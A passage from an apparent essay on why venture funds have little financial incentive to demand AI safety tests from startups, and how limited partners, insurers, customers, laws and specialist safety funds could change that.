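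The test is worth far more to outsiders than to the fund. If the accident would do them $1 billion of damage, the test saves them $10 million on average, or $8 million after allowing for the one-in-five chance that the founders avoid the test by choosing another fund. The cautious fund bears the whole cost of requiring the test, but society doesn't lose the $4 million, because a rival fund makes that profit instead.

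The problem would almost disappear if every fund demanded the same test, since founders could no longer avoid the test by choosing another investor. So a shared pledge is sensible in principle, but the 2023 pledge didn't require any particular test, and many of the richest funds didn't sign it. If nine of ten interested funds insist on a test, the founders can still take the tenth fund's money. The joke about a list of investors to avoid suggests that at least some founders would.

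A law could make the test mandatory for every startup, but many venture investors have opposed such laws. Andreessen Horowitz's Martin Casado was a particularly forceful opponent of California's SB 1047, as Brice (2024) reports in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*. In December 2024, Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation. Eight months later, his firm was helping to fund the political group Leading the Future.

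### What could make caution pay

Limited partners have the most direct influence over a fund, because its manager needs their money for the next one. Suppose a pension fund supplies $50 million of a $500 million fund. At a 2% annual fee, it pays the manager $1 million a year, or $10 million over ten years. In the contested-deal example, being cautious loses the fund $4 million on average, and the manager's share of that loss is $800,000. If the pension fund refuses to invest again and nobody replaces it, the manager loses $10 million in fees, as much as it would lose by being cautious on about twelve such deals.

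Amnesty International wants limited partners to use this power by backing only firms that have a human rights policy and carry out thorough checks. It also wants governments to require this of public pension funds and others that invest taxpayers' money.

Many limited partners worry about AI but can't judge what managers tell them about it. VentureESG, a group that promotes responsible investing, interviewed 26 of the largest around the start of 2025. Three out of four thought the harm that AI and data technology could do to others posed a significant long-term investment risk, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. Only 19% felt they had enough expertise to develop an approach to responsible investing in this field, compared with 75% for environmental, social and governance issues in general. Most relied on the knowledge of the managers they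 were supposed to assess.

Training could help investors act on their safety commitments. The Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* offers guides for investors and describes a Stanford meeting of funds and limited partners that together represented more than $4 trillion. That total includes all the money the attendees represented, whether or not any of it depends on a safety check. The most successful managers can also easily replace a demanding limited partner, so an investor who wants access to them may not insist on much.

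Insurers could do some of the safety checking for investors, at least for losses they are willing to cover. A fund that can't judge a network-repair agent could require the startup to buy insurance and rely on the insurer's examination. Stricter liability would give startups a reason to buy the insurance, but the fund would not be liable unless the law made investors themselves responsible. Amnesty International wants governments to make investors responsible for human rights harms and to make checks compulsory, which would also stop careless funds from undercutting careful ones.

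Customers might do more than either, at least to prevent everyday failures. A bank that lets an AI agent into its network will probably want to see independent test results before it signs. The startup can then show investors the same report, so a fund that asks for one causes no delay and is unlikely to lose the deal.

Small funds that specialise in AI safety can accept losing popular deals if their own backers care about more than returns. But these funds have little chance of influencing an established lab. A $50 million fund that put all its money into Anthropic's May 2026 round would have supplied less than 0.1% of it. Such investors matter more when a lab is new, as Jaan Tallinn did at Anthropic.

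A specialist fund can also back companies that test AI systems, monitor them or protect them from theft. Those companies could supply the outside tests that other investors need. But if the fund owns 10% of a testing company when it sells its stake, the company must be worth $500 million for the sale to return the fund's entire $50 million. Few testing companies are likely to become that valuable unless customers, insurers or governments require AI developers to buy their services.
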